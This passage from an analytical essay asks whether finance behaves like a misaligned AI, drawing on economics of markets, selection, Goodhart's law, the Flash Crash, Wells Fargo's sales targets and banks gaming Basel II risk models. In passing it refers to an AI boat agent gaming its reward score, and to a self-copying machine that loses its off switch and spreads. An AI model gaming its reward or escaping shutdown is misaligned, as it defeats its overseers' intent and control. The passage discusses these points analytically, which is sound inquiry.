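There are good reasons to doubt that the market has a goal of its own. The weights come from the distribution of wealth people bring to the market. If a government moved 40 per cent of the total wealth from the richer person to the poorer one before they traded, the same market would split the bread 50 to 50. An AI with a goal would have a reason to obstruct a change to that goal, but nothing in Negishi's market pushes the weights back to 0.9 and 0.1. (The richer person might well lobby against the transfer, but that is the richer person's goal, not the market's.) As Argenziano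 and Gilboa put it, competitive markets accept inequality rather than generate it. The trade in the example made both people better off.

The result is also weaker than it seems, because in this kind of model every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing, maximises some weighted sum. Finding the weights describes the outcome, and Negishi introduced them to prove that an equilibrium exists. Some climate economists later did give their models a goal, by having them maximise a sum with these weights. They chose these weights because equal ones would require immediate transfers from rich regions to poor ones, whatever happened to the climate.

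Negishi also assumed ideal conditions, in which nobody is big enough to influence prices, firms don't become more productive just by growing, and people's satisfaction depends only on what they consume. A bank violates the first assumption if its trades move the market, and the last if its failure would ruin others. So real financial markets don't generally maximise even the wealth-weighted sum.

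### Can one shopper stand in for everyone?

Negishi's result covers one equilibrium at a time. To show that a market has a goal, we would also need to show that the combined choices of the people in it stay consistent when prices change, as the choices of one rational person with settled preferences would.

In general they need not. Three economists, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu, established this in the early 1970s. As Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains, the theorem concerns excess demand, the amount people want at given prices minus the amount they already have. When economists add up the excess demands of many well-behaved consumers, the total is sure to keep only three properties:

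- it changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change;
- its total value is zero, because people can only spend what they have;
- it depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price makes no difference.

Debreu showed that for any pattern with these properties, some population of ordinary consumers would produce it, as long as no price gets too close to zero. So even when each person chooses consistently, their combined choices can be inconsistent.

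For example, suppose a baker owns 20 loaves and a winemaker owns 20 bottles. The baker always wants two loaves with each bottle, and the winemaker always wants two bottles with each loaf. If a loaf costs $2 and a bottle costs $1, the baker has $40, and two loaves and a bottle cost $5, so the baker wants 16 loaves and 8 bottles. The winemaker has $20, and two bottles and a loaf cost $4, so the winemaker wants 5 loaves and 10 bottles. Together they want 21 loaves and 18 bottles. If a loaf costs $1 and a bottle costs $2, they want 18 loaves and 21 bottles.

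Each of them is consistent, but a single shopper with $60 and settled preferences would not make both choices. Making both would mean spending all $60 on 21 loaves and 18 bottles at the first prices, when 18 loaves and 21 bottles would have cost only $57. At the second prices, it would mean spending $60 on 18 loaves and 21 bottles, when 21 loaves and 18 bottles would have cost only $57. The combined purchases follow this pattern because the baker likes bread and is richer when bread is expensive.

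The market in this example doesn't even move towards its equilibrium, in which a loaf and a bottle cost the same. When bread costs twice as much as wine, people want 21 loaves but there are only 20, so the shortage would tend to push the price of bread even higher.

The theorem is consistent with Negishi, because someone can always invent a consumer who would choose what the whole economy chooses at one particular equilibrium. Kirman calls this a standard "trick" in macroeconomics, and warns that the invented consumer will usually stop matching the real ones as soon as policy changes. As one example, Kirman cites Kupiec and Sharpe's work on margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. A new requirement affects only some investors, so the invented consumer who matched the market before the change no longer matches it afterwards. If that consumer's preferences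 were the market's goal, the new requirement would have changed that goal.

Even when one imaginary consumer matches the group's choices both before and after a change, its preferences may differ from what people want. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the imaginary consumer prefers situation *a* to situation *b*, while both of the real people it represents prefer *b* to *a*. Anyone who inferred the market's "goal" from its choices and helped to achieve it would make both people worse off.

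Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, set a stricter test by asking when the average of many people's utilities can be the utility of one person of the same type. When each person consumes their own share, this is possible only if everybody values each extra unit as much as the last, so the logarithmic utilities in the bread example fail. A group whose members share a single reward also fails if each member has a constant attitude to risk but those attitudes differ, because the group's collective attitude shifts towards that of its less cautious members as the reward grows.

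These theorems show what can happen, but real markets may be better behaved. Combined demand looks like one person's demand if, for example, everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income. Kirman thinks few economists would find such assumptions plausible. Anyone who says what "the market wants" therefore has to show that the market has preferences.

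### Goals that come from who survives

Selection offers a different explanation of apparent goals, and a better one for finance. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict much about business without assuming anyone maximises profit. If thousands of drivers leave Chicago by roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations, then after a few hours every car still moving will be on that road. An observer might conclude that those drivers had planned well, although they were just lucky.

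Firms that make losses run out of money. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) quotes Alchian as saying that the reasoning or motive behind a profit doesn't matter, and that a firm needs only "positive profits, not maximum profits" to survive. So the surviving banks' profits don't show that each of them, or the system, has maximum profit as its goal.

Selection can also act on wealth. Suppose two investment funds start with $100 million each and both earn 10 per cent a year. At the end of each year, the first pays out 5 per cent of its wealth to its owners and the second pays out 20 per cent. The first fund's wealth is multiplied each year by 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, and the second's by 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88. After 20 years the second has less than $8 million and the first has about $241 million, which is about 97 per cent of the total. The rate of return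 does not affect this share, provided both funds earn the same rate.

Nobody intended this result. The first fund's managers may have been cautious, or may never have reviewed the payout rule. But someone who looked only at year 20 would find nearly all the money in a fund that keeps it, and might conclude that finance seeks to accumulate. Lê describes Land's capital in much the same way, but the two funds show how accumulation can spread without being anyone's goal. The second fund may even have done its job better. If its owners were pensioners who wanted an income, they got one, and the money they spent isn't counted in the 97 per cent.

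Blume and Easley worked out who survives in a more general model. Each trader has a discount factor β, which is higher for people who are more willing to wait, and a set of beliefs about what will happen. The trader's survival index is

s = ln(β) − I

where I measures how far the beliefs are from the true probabilities and equals zero if they are exactly right. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually vanishes, in the sense that their consumption shrinks towards nothing. Attitudes to risk drop out entirely.

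Patience can therefore make up for being wrong. Suppose people bet repeatedly on a fair coin. One trader knows that the coin is fair and consumes 5 per cent of their wealth each period, as a trader with logarithmic utility and a β of 0.95 would. Another thinks that heads has a 60 per cent chance but consumes only 2 per cent. The first trader's index is about −0.051 and the second's is about −0.041, so the second trader ends up with almost all the wealth. From then on, market prices reflect a 60 per cent chance of heads. Nothing has malfunctioned, although finance would have failed here if its goal were to find the truth.

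The model requires complete markets, in which people can trade every risk separately. Blume and Easley show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that the conclusions may not hold when markets are incomplete. Real markets are incomplete because people can't trade many risks, and they can't buy insurance against a disappointing career, for example. In incomplete markets, attitudes to risk can affect who survives, and traders with accurate beliefs may lose out to equally patient traders whose beliefs are less accurate.

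Selection also responds to obstacles differently from an agent with a goal. If a government made both funds pay out 20 per cent, their shares of the total would stop changing. An agent determined to accumulate would look for another way to do so. The funds' managers might look for one if they wanted their funds to grow, but selection itself cannot.

### Do companies evolve?

Given enough time, selection could perhaps build something more purposeful, just as evolution, which has no goals, produced animals that do. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that companies copy themselves too poorly for this to happen.

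The argument starts from an equation by George Price, a theorist of evolution:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

A trait spreads to the extent that those who have it out-reproduce those who don't. For the effects of selection to accumulate, offspring must also inherit the trait accurately. DNA passes from parent to child with about one error per hundred million letters, so a 3 per cent advantage has time to spread through a population over 768 generations, and further changes can then build on it. A company sometimes spins off another company, but much of a company's character comes from its leading executives, who can't be copied into the new one. If a company barely resembles its great-great-grandparent, the effects of earlier selection have been lost.

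Yudkowsky accepts that badly run companies go bankrupt, but compares this to the survival of stars. Short-lived stars are less likely to be in the sky at any given time, so the visible ones tend to be long-lived. Stars don't pass their longevity on to new stars, and nobody expects to find intricate mechanisms inside a star for making it burn longer. People design the intricate parts of a company, and bankruptcy only eliminates some of the results.

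This is a strong objection to the idea that finance evolved its own defences, but it doesn't apply to the example of the two funds. The average payout rate, weighted by each fund's wealth, falls from 12.5 per cent to about 11.9 per cent after one year and about 5.5 per cent after 20, as Price's equation predicts. The funds don't need offspring for this to happen. Each only has to keep behaving as it did the year before while its wealth grows or shrinks.

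Imitation might also serve as a form of inheritance, as Alchian suggested. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the same point, that companies copy each other's successful ideas. Another commenter doubted that they copy very well, noting that few American companies had adopted W. Edwards Deming's quality-control methods, even after decades of effort by Deming and others. A third pointed out that selection can have dramatic effects in one step. If one self-copying machine lost its off switch, its descendants could take over without becoming any more complex.

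So selection among banks and funds can probably make a simple habit common, such as retaining earnings or taking a risk that usually pays. It is much less likely to have produced an elaborate strategy for defeating regulators. If a bank has one of those, its lawyers and lobbyists almost certainly designed it. (Software copies itself exactly, so Yudkowsky's objection is weaker for AI systems.)

### Can anyone read a goal off effects?

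Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does would settle this question without further analysis. By that standard, if finance enriches its own staff and has occasional crises, then doing so is its purpose, whatever bankers or economists say. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, defends the maxim as a starting point, arguing that people who want to understand an institution should assume it was designed to produce exactly the results it does, and that "the machine is never broken".

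Alexander (2025) replied with a list of purposes that nobody would accept. Under the maxim, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure everybody and often fails because cancer is hard to cure. The buses exist to carry passengers, and the emissions are a side effect. The maxim does not distinguish a system's purpose from its failures and side effects. Alexander also found that when people on social media applied it to a particular case, they nearly always named the worst thing the system did as its purpose.

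The maxim's defenders had better versions of it. One reader explained that Beer, a management consultant, used it to stop clients from defending a failing system by restating what it was supposed to do. In *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025), Alexander agreed that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, people should consider whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. But he said they then have to investigate, because the task might be difficult, or several groups might want different things. For example, a reader blamed high house prices on a government that wanted to enrich homeowners. Alexander thinks environmentalists, opponents of gentrification and people who like quiet suburbs all contribute, and that homeowners' wish for higher prices is one of the less important causes.

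Alexander imagines a New York department devoted to emitting carbon dioxide, where people sometimes ride motorcycles along the pipes to get around. Like the city's bus system, the department would both move people and pollute. But if someone offered each of them a cheap way to stop emitting, the bus system would accept and the department would refuse. An observer can therefore learn something about a system's goal from its behaviour, but only by watching how it responds when circumstances change.

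Donella Meadows, an influential writer on systems, similarly advised watching a system for a while and deducing its purpose from how it behaves. The reader who quoted Meadows to Alexander added that modern capitalism seems to adapt when people push against it and to continue towards results that nobody intended. Alexander conceded that talk of purpose makes sense for an undesigned system "with no humans in it". This concession doesn't help much with finance, because the system contains people, many of whom designed parts of it.

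In the 1970s, American law limited the interest that banks could pay on most savings. When interest rates elsewhere rose well above the limit, savers moved their money into money market funds, a new kind of fund that the limit didn't cover. Savers wanted more interest and fund managers wanted fees, and those two motives explain everything that happened, though it can look as though the financial system itself found a way around an obstacle. Under List's test, we have reason to believe in a goal if we can't explain what happened without it. That gives us reason to believe in the goals of the savers and fund managers, but no reason yet to believe that the system has a goal of its own.

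## How intelligent is the financial system?

Something can be very capable without having a goal of its own, as a calculator is at arithmetic. But the second premise of the case against finance requires a broader ability that also works in new situations and against opposition. Some writers go further and call companies or markets "superintelligent", which would mean they are far better than people at nearly every mental task. Whether they outperform people depends a lot on the task.

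### What prices compute

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked how a society can use knowledge that no single person has. Much of this knowledge is practical rather than scientific, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty or a factory manager's knowledge of which machine is idle. A planning office could hardly collect such facts before they went out of date, and its statistics would leave out the details that made the facts useful.

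Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a large mine closes and the price of tin goes up. A company that makes food cans might use a thinner coating, and another might switch to glass. Glass then becomes a little more expensive, so other people use less of it. None of them needs to know about the mine, and they would do the same if tin had become scarce because of a new use for it. Hayek thought it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could have reached the same solution. He called the price system "a system of telecommunications" and admitted that its adjustments are probably never perfect.

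This is the best reason to call a market intelligent, since the market solves a problem that none of its participants could solve alone. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, groups markets with bureaucracies, democracies and large language models as systems that condense more human knowledge than anyone could hold. The condensing loses a lot of information. A car battery manufacturer learns what lithium costs, but not how it is mined or whether the price is high because of a strike that will end next week.

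Farrell denies that any of these systems is intelligent or can make choices on its own behalf. That is debatable for language models, but it seems right for markets, because people do all the planning that follows a rise in the price of tin.

### Why prices can't contain everything

Suppose it costs $50,000 to find out whether a company's new drug works. If the share price already reflected the answer, nobody would pay to find out. But if nobody paid, the price couldn't reflect the answer, and anyone who did pay could make a profit, so neither situation can last.

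*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this puzzle. A share pays θ + ε. A trader can learn θ in advance by paying c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay can still look at the price, which tends to be high when informed traders are buying. But the price also moves because the supply of shares varies for unrelated reasons, so uninformed traders can't infer θ exactly. Traders keep buying the information until it is worth no more than c.

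When some traders buy the information and others don't, the equations in the model give the squared correlation between the price and θ as

ρ² = 1 − (exp(2ac) − 1)/n

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If ρ² were 1, the price would reveal θ completely. When n is 1 and ac is 0.05, ρ² is about 0.89. If the cost of the information doubles, ρ² falls to about 0.78.

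The amount of noise in the supply of shares doesn't appear in the formula. More noise hides more of what informed traders know, but this makes the information more valuable, so more traders buy it. In this model the two effects cancel exactly. Without any noise, though, the market has no equilibrium if the information is cheap enough to be worth buying when nobody else has it. The reason is the same as in the drug example.

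Even a market that works well leaves its prices slightly wrong, by enough to pay the people who correct them. Beating the market can still be very hard. An ordinary investor who thinks a large company's shares are too cheap is probably mistaken, because professionals have already spent money looking for such bargains.

### How accurate are share prices?

Robert Shiller published a test of share prices in 1981, in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* If a share price is a forecast of the value of future dividends, it should vary less than that value does. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $80 or $120, with equal chances. A sensible forecaster will say $100 if they know nothing more, and $80 or $120 if they know the outcome, but never $50 or $150.

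Shiller used American share indexes from as early as 1871 to calculate what the shares would have been worth each year to an investor who knew all the later dividends. After adjustments for inflation and long-run growth, actual prices varied five to thirteen times as much as these values. Critics replied that managers keep dividends smooth, which makes later dividends look more predictable than the companies' prospects were. Investors may also have good reasons to value future dividends less in some years than in others. These objections weaken the conclusion that investors were irrational, but they also make it harder to read the level of the market as a forecast of anything in particular.

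A second kind of test compares companies with each other. Bai, Philippon and Savov (2016), in *Have financial markets become more informative?*, studied companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 1960 to 2014. For each year, they measured how well differences in market valuations predicted differences in earnings one, three and five years later, allowing for current earnings and sector. Between 1960 and 2010, the variation in earnings that could be predicted from valuations rose by 60 per cent at three years and 80 per cent at five, but only modestly at one year.

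If managers simply told investors more, prices would predict earnings better even though investors had worked nothing out themselves, and managers would learn nothing new from the prices. Bai and colleagues therefore looked for signs that investors were contributing information of their own. Prices had become better at predicting companies' spending on research and development, but not their spending on buildings and equipment. The improvement was also larger among companies with many professional investors, and among growth companies, where outsiders who can compare many firms may have an advantage over managers. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, as they acknowledge.

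There are other reasons for caution. In a 2012 version of the same work for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Bai and colleagues found that the information in stock and bond prices had not increased since 1960. Even in the published version, prices outside the S&P 500 seem to have become less informative. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in the kinds of company that sell shares to the public.

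socialscience.international's *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* points to two later studies that divide the question further. Farboodi and colleagues found that prices had become more informative about large growth companies but not about small ones. Dessaint, Frésard and Foucault studied analysts' forecasts instead of prices, and found that new sources of data such as social media improved short-term forecasts and made long-term ones worse. Analysts seem to have moved their attention to whatever had become cheap to find out, which is roughly what Grossman and Stiglitz would lead one to expect.

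Shiller's result and the 2016 result can both be true. As the economist Paul Samuelson argued, investors may be good at judging which of two companies will earn more but bad at judging whether shares as a whole are too expensive. Either way, fifty years of cheaper computers and much more data seem to have made prices moderately better predictors of large companies' earnings. That is an achievement, but it is far from the runaway self-improvement that people fear from AI.

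### Where organisations beat individuals

Unlike markets, banks and funds can choose a strategy and carry it out. They are clearly superhuman at work that people can divide among themselves. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because one group can work on the wings while another works on the engines. In the same way, a large bank can check thousands of mortgage applications in a day.

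Strategy is harder to divide among many people. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", tens of thousands of people who discussed their moves online and voted on them. A company that needed to win at Go in 2010 could have hired the strongest player available, but a committee wouldn't have made that player much stronger.

Business strategy is probably more like chess, which depends on individual skill, than like designing an airliner, which combines the work of many people. When a company outwits its rivals, it is usually because a few people at the top are unusually good, and large companies often make decisions that their own staff can see are foolish. Share prices quite often fall when a company announces a plan, which suggests that outsiders have noticed something the board missed. A company could get some of the benefits of a market internally by letting employees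 bet on whether a project will finish on time, but very few do.

### The best of a thousand ideas

An organisation can also ask many people for ideas and use the best one. To see how much this helps, suppose that the quality of a person's idea follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the ideas are independent and the organisation always recognises the best, the average quality of its choice is:

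| Number of ideas | Average quality of the best |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 197 |

Going from one idea to a hundred adds 50 points, and the next 900 ideas add only 15. Asking all eight billion people would raise the average to about 228. A group of a thousand is still impressive, since one person has an idea better than 165 less than once in a thousand attempts, but every idea the group uses still comes from one of its members.

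The assumptions are also too generous. People in the same bank went to similar universities and read the same reports, so their ideas resemble each other. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is 0.5, the best of a thousand averages 146 instead of 165. The organisation also has to recognise the best idea. If its judgment of each idea has a random error, also with a standard deviation of 20, the average for the idea it chooses falls further, to about 126. An organisation that judged perfectly would get roughly the same result from seven independent ideas.

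The best ideas are the hardest to recognize. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that expert commentators thought was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. If an employee had suggested that move to a company playing Go, its managers would almost certainly have rejected it.

Markets are more open to unpopular ideas than companies are, because an idea needs only one investor willing to back it rather than the approval of management. A few investors bet against American mortgage securities before 2008 and made fortunes. But their bets didn't move prices soon enough to stop others from buying the securities, so the system as a whole didn't act on what these investors had recognized.

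### Does automated trading remove the speed limit?

Adding people lets an organisation get more work done in a day, but it doesn't make any one person think faster. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers in about a tenth of the time one person would need, by taking a hundred each, but they can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. An organisation that has to pass a decision through several people will usually react more slowly than any of them would alone.

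Trading programs remove this limit for some decisions, and O'Reilly cites the speed of markets as evidence that finance is escaping human control. The main example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 1,000 points during the day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*.

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint account of the crash that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. Investors were already nervous when, at 2.32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. (The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, and investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall.) The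 company had set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.

That rule was risky because volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. If 100,000 contracts had changed hands in the previous minute, the program was set to sell 9,000 in the next, whether long-term investors had bought those 100,000 or short-term traders had passed the same few contracts back and forth.

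By 2.45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds, though traders could still place orders. When trading restarted, the price steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling, and between 2.40 and 3.00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 levels. By 3.08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it started.

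Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts bought and sold all day but held few contracts for long, and they had accounted for about a third of trading on the earlier days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

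The relationship between price changes and these traders' buying and selling was the same during the crash as before it. They bought at first as the price fell, but shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. The two findings are compatible because habits that do little harm on a normal day can deepen a fall when everyone else is trying to sell.

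O'Reilly instead blames trading algorithms that responded to "market manipulation by a rogue human trader", presumably Navinder Sarao. Sarao traded from London and pleaded guilty in 2016 to misleading other traders by placing orders he intended to cancel. He may have contributed, but the regulators' account starts with a mutual fund carelessly making an ordinary sale. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", and also pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers. O'Reilly says that the Dow took thirty-six minutes to fall, but in the regulators' timeline the whole episode, including the recovery, lasted that long.

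Neither version supports the idea of a superior intelligence. If O'Reilly is right, one person fooled some of the fastest trading programs in the world. If the regulators are right, one program followed its users' instructions exactly, like the boat in the lagoon, and other programs kept running as usual in a situation their designers hadn't planned for.

The fast programs were very good at a much narrower task, forecasting prices over the next few seconds. On the three days before the crash, when the 16 accounts bought more than they sold in a given second, the price tended to rise in the next second and was still higher 20 seconds later. No human trader could compete with that. But a program can make such a forecast without any information about what the companies in the index do or what is likely to happen to them next year.

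General planning means working out what to do in a situation nobody has prepared for, over months or years, against people who are also planning. An AI that could do this at the speed of a trading program would be dangerous in a way that the programs of 2010 were not. Newer AI agents can do some planning, but in 2010 the firms that owned the programs still did it, at human speed. Regulators also worked at human speed, and the SEC approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares about five weeks after the flash crash.

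## Does finance optimise for the wrong measures?

A bank's directors can't listen to every conversation with a customer, and a regulator can't see how likely a loan is to fail, so both rely on measures. These can go wrong in the way the boat's score did. The third premise of the case against finance, that its goals diverge from ours, has better evidence than the first two. Economists and investigators have repeatedly compared what people in finance aimed at with what others wanted from them.

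### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, encountered the problem while studying money. The Bank had asked for a test of whether incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people in Britain would hold. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the results published in 1970 suggested they could. The Bank used this finding to argue for ending its direct limits on bank lending, since it could apparently control the amount of money by changing interest rates instead.

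The limits ended in 1971, and within two years broad money, which includes deposits that earn interest, had grown far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform, which left banks free to compete for deposits. They raised the interest they paid so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. The equation for a narrower measure of money, which the Bank was not relying on, continued to work.

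Similar equations failed in most developed countries at about that time. The equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen to watch. In a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia, Goodhart wrote that when a government relies on a statistical regularity to control something, "that regularity will collapse". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

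The British banks were responding to new rules, not trying to fool anyone, and the old relationship had depended on the old rules. A measure can mislead even when nobody responds to it. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in investment funds' returns. If a fund beat the average by 10 percentage points, skill accounts for about 5 of them, on average, because picking a fund for its high return also selects for luck.

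Goodhart's law does not always hold, since many targets remain useful. A forecaster who knows what it costs people to manipulate their data can, for some kinds of cost, allow for the manipulation in advance (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023, *Goodhart's law and machine learning*), but regulators seldom know that cost.

### Paying for what can be counted

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, started from a puzzle. Workers respond strongly to bonuses, so why do so many employers pay a fixed wage? Their answer is that most jobs include several tasks, and some are much harder to measure than others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests leave out. (They mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a state test in order to improve her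 own rating.)

A simple version of their model fits a bank branch. An employee spends t₁ hours a week selling accounts, which the bank can count, and t₂ hours advising customers, which it can't. The employee finds the two equally tiring and will do a reasonable week's work for a salary. If the bank adds a bonus of α dollars for each hour's worth of sales, the employee chooses the hours that maximise

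αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where C is what the effort costs the employee, in dollars. Moving an hour from advice to selling leaves C unchanged and earns another α dollars. So even a small bonus drives t₂ to zero.

Suppose the employee's week is worth 50√(t₁t₂) dollars to the bank, because an account that doesn't suit the customer is soon closed. An employee on a salary who divides 40 hours equally between selling and advice produces $1,000. If a bonus leads them to work 50 hours and spend them all selling, they produce nothing. If they keep 5 of those hours for advice out of conscience, they produce $750, despite working a quarter more than the salaried employee.

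The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonuses should be for any other task that competes with it for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, or forbid some activities.

The fixed wage works because people bring their own motives to a job, such as pride in doing it properly. The boat's designers didn't have that option, because a program that learns only from its reward learns nothing if the reward is the same whatever it does. A bank can therefore avoid the proxy problem in a way that a designer using reinforcement learning can't.

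### Working up to the edge of the rules

A measure can be a limit as well as a target. LaCroix and Bengio argue that anything that optimises under explicit rules tends to end up at the edge of what the rules allow.

For example, suppose a bank has $150 million to lend. Mortgages earn it 1 per cent a year and business loans earn 1.5 per cent. Regulators also require capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The bank has $8 million of it, and needs $4 for every $100 of mortgages and $8 for every $100 of business loans. Some of its choices, in millions of dollars, are:

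| Mortgages | Business loans | Capital required | Yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 100 | 8.0 | 1.50 |
| 80 | 40 | 6.4 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 50 | 8.0 | 1.75 |

The last choice is the best available, and it uses all the money and all the capital. A theorem of linear programming guarantees that when profits and limits are all linear, as they are here, at least one best solution lies at a corner where limits meet.

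Suppose the regulator made a mistake, and business loans are risky enough to need $10 of capital per $100. The bank at the corner then needs $9 million but has only $8 million. A bank with the same capital that had stopped at 80 and 40 would need $7.2 million, so it would still be safe. An error in a rule does the most damage when somebody is operating at the rule's limit.

LaCroix and Bengio concede that the theorem doesn't cover every problem, and mention non-convex ones, where a search can get stuck on a solution that is only the best nearby. It also doesn't cover some ordinary problems. For example, if each extra business loan earned less than the one before, the bank might stop well short of its limit. Their informal test is to ask whether a company would make more money without the rule. Companies lobby against rules, so the answer must often be yes. This shows that some rules bind,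 but others don't. Many banks hold more capital than they have to, partly because falling below the minimum by accident would be expensive.

They propose relying less on precise rules and more on broad principles, which people apply with judgement. They take this idea from the history of AI, where programs that learned from examples overtook programs that followed handwritten rules at jobs such as translation. But the boat also learned from experience, and it still went round in circles. Learning helps a program recognise things that nobody can define, but that alone doesn't make the program pursue them.

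### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted its customers to do more of their banking with it. It measured this by the number of accounts and cards it sold them, and set its branches demanding sales targets. Employees who couldn't honestly meet the targets opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. When regulators announced a $185 million fine in September 2016, the estimate was that customers might not have authorised about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications. The bank later raised the estimate to about 3.5 million accounts.

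These accounts earned the bank almost nothing. Only about 85,000 of the original 1.5 million had incurred any fees, which came to roughly $2 million. So the measure was bad for the bank as well as its customers, and the years Wells Fargo spent paying employees to open empty accounts are hard to reconcile with the idea that it ruthlessly maximises profit.

The bank's independent directors then had a law firm investigate. The firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). JD Supra's *The Axe Falls on Wells Fargo* summarises the root cause as a decentralised structure combined with an aggressive sales programme, which senior managers in the retail division controlled. The directors were partly investigating their own failure, so there is reason for caution about how they divided the blame.

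The gap was easy to detect. Branch employees knew about it, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on it in 2013, and the bank had dismissed thousands of people over it. But Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself* recounts that Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division, kept the number of dismissals from the board. OpenAI's researchers could watch the boat catch fire and had no reason to hide it, whereas one of the people best placed to report the problem at Wells Fargo was responsible for the programme that caused it. The board eventually took back another $47 million of Tolstedt's pay and $28 million from John Stumpf, the former chief executive, according to Wells Fargo (2017).

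### Banks' own estimates of risk

Older capital rules put loans into a few broad categories and required the same amount of capital for every loan in a category, which gave banks little reason to prefer the safer ones. Regulators wanted capital to match risk, so the international standard Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use supervisor-approved models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting in the next year. The measure of risk was therefore the bank's own estimate, and the lower that estimate was, the less capital the bank needed.

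Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new rules and others still waiting. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this gap to compare pairs of banks that had lent to the same company and were estimating its chance of default in the same year. One bank's loan was under the new rules and the other's was not, so only the first bank could hold less capital by choosing a lower estimate.

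The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that didn't. This reduced the capital required for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. If regulators had used actual default rates instead, banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital for the loans under the new rules, an increase of 76 per cent.

An honest mistake could explain low estimates, but it fits badly with the rest of the evidence. Banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests that the people setting the prices knew about the risk. The underestimates were also worst where they paid best, at banks that were short of capital and for borrowers who looked safest. (The formula is steepest for safe borrowers, so a small reduction in the estimate saves a lot of capital.)

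The banks underestimated defaults mostly on new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2010 by about a percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimate stayed about the same, so the banks had not simply revised their old numbers. Behn and colleagues liken the result to Goodhart's law, since the reform changed the bankers' incentives and the models then performed worse.

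Supervisors had examined all of these models and missed the problem, understandably, since a single bank might have more than 100 of them with thousands of parameters. Three economists later found it in loan records held by the German central bank.

This evidence complicates LaCroix and Bengio's advice to use more judgement and fewer mechanical rules, because the gap between required capital and actual losses was wider where banks had more discretion. Behn and colleagues suggest that cruder rules may work better when cheating is hard to detect. Both positions can be right if it matters who does the judging. A judge usually has nothing to gain from the verdict, whereas a bank saves money by deciding that its borrowers are safe. The reform may also have done some good, because the banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. Nobody has worked out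 whether that was worth the extra risk.

### Triple-A mortgages

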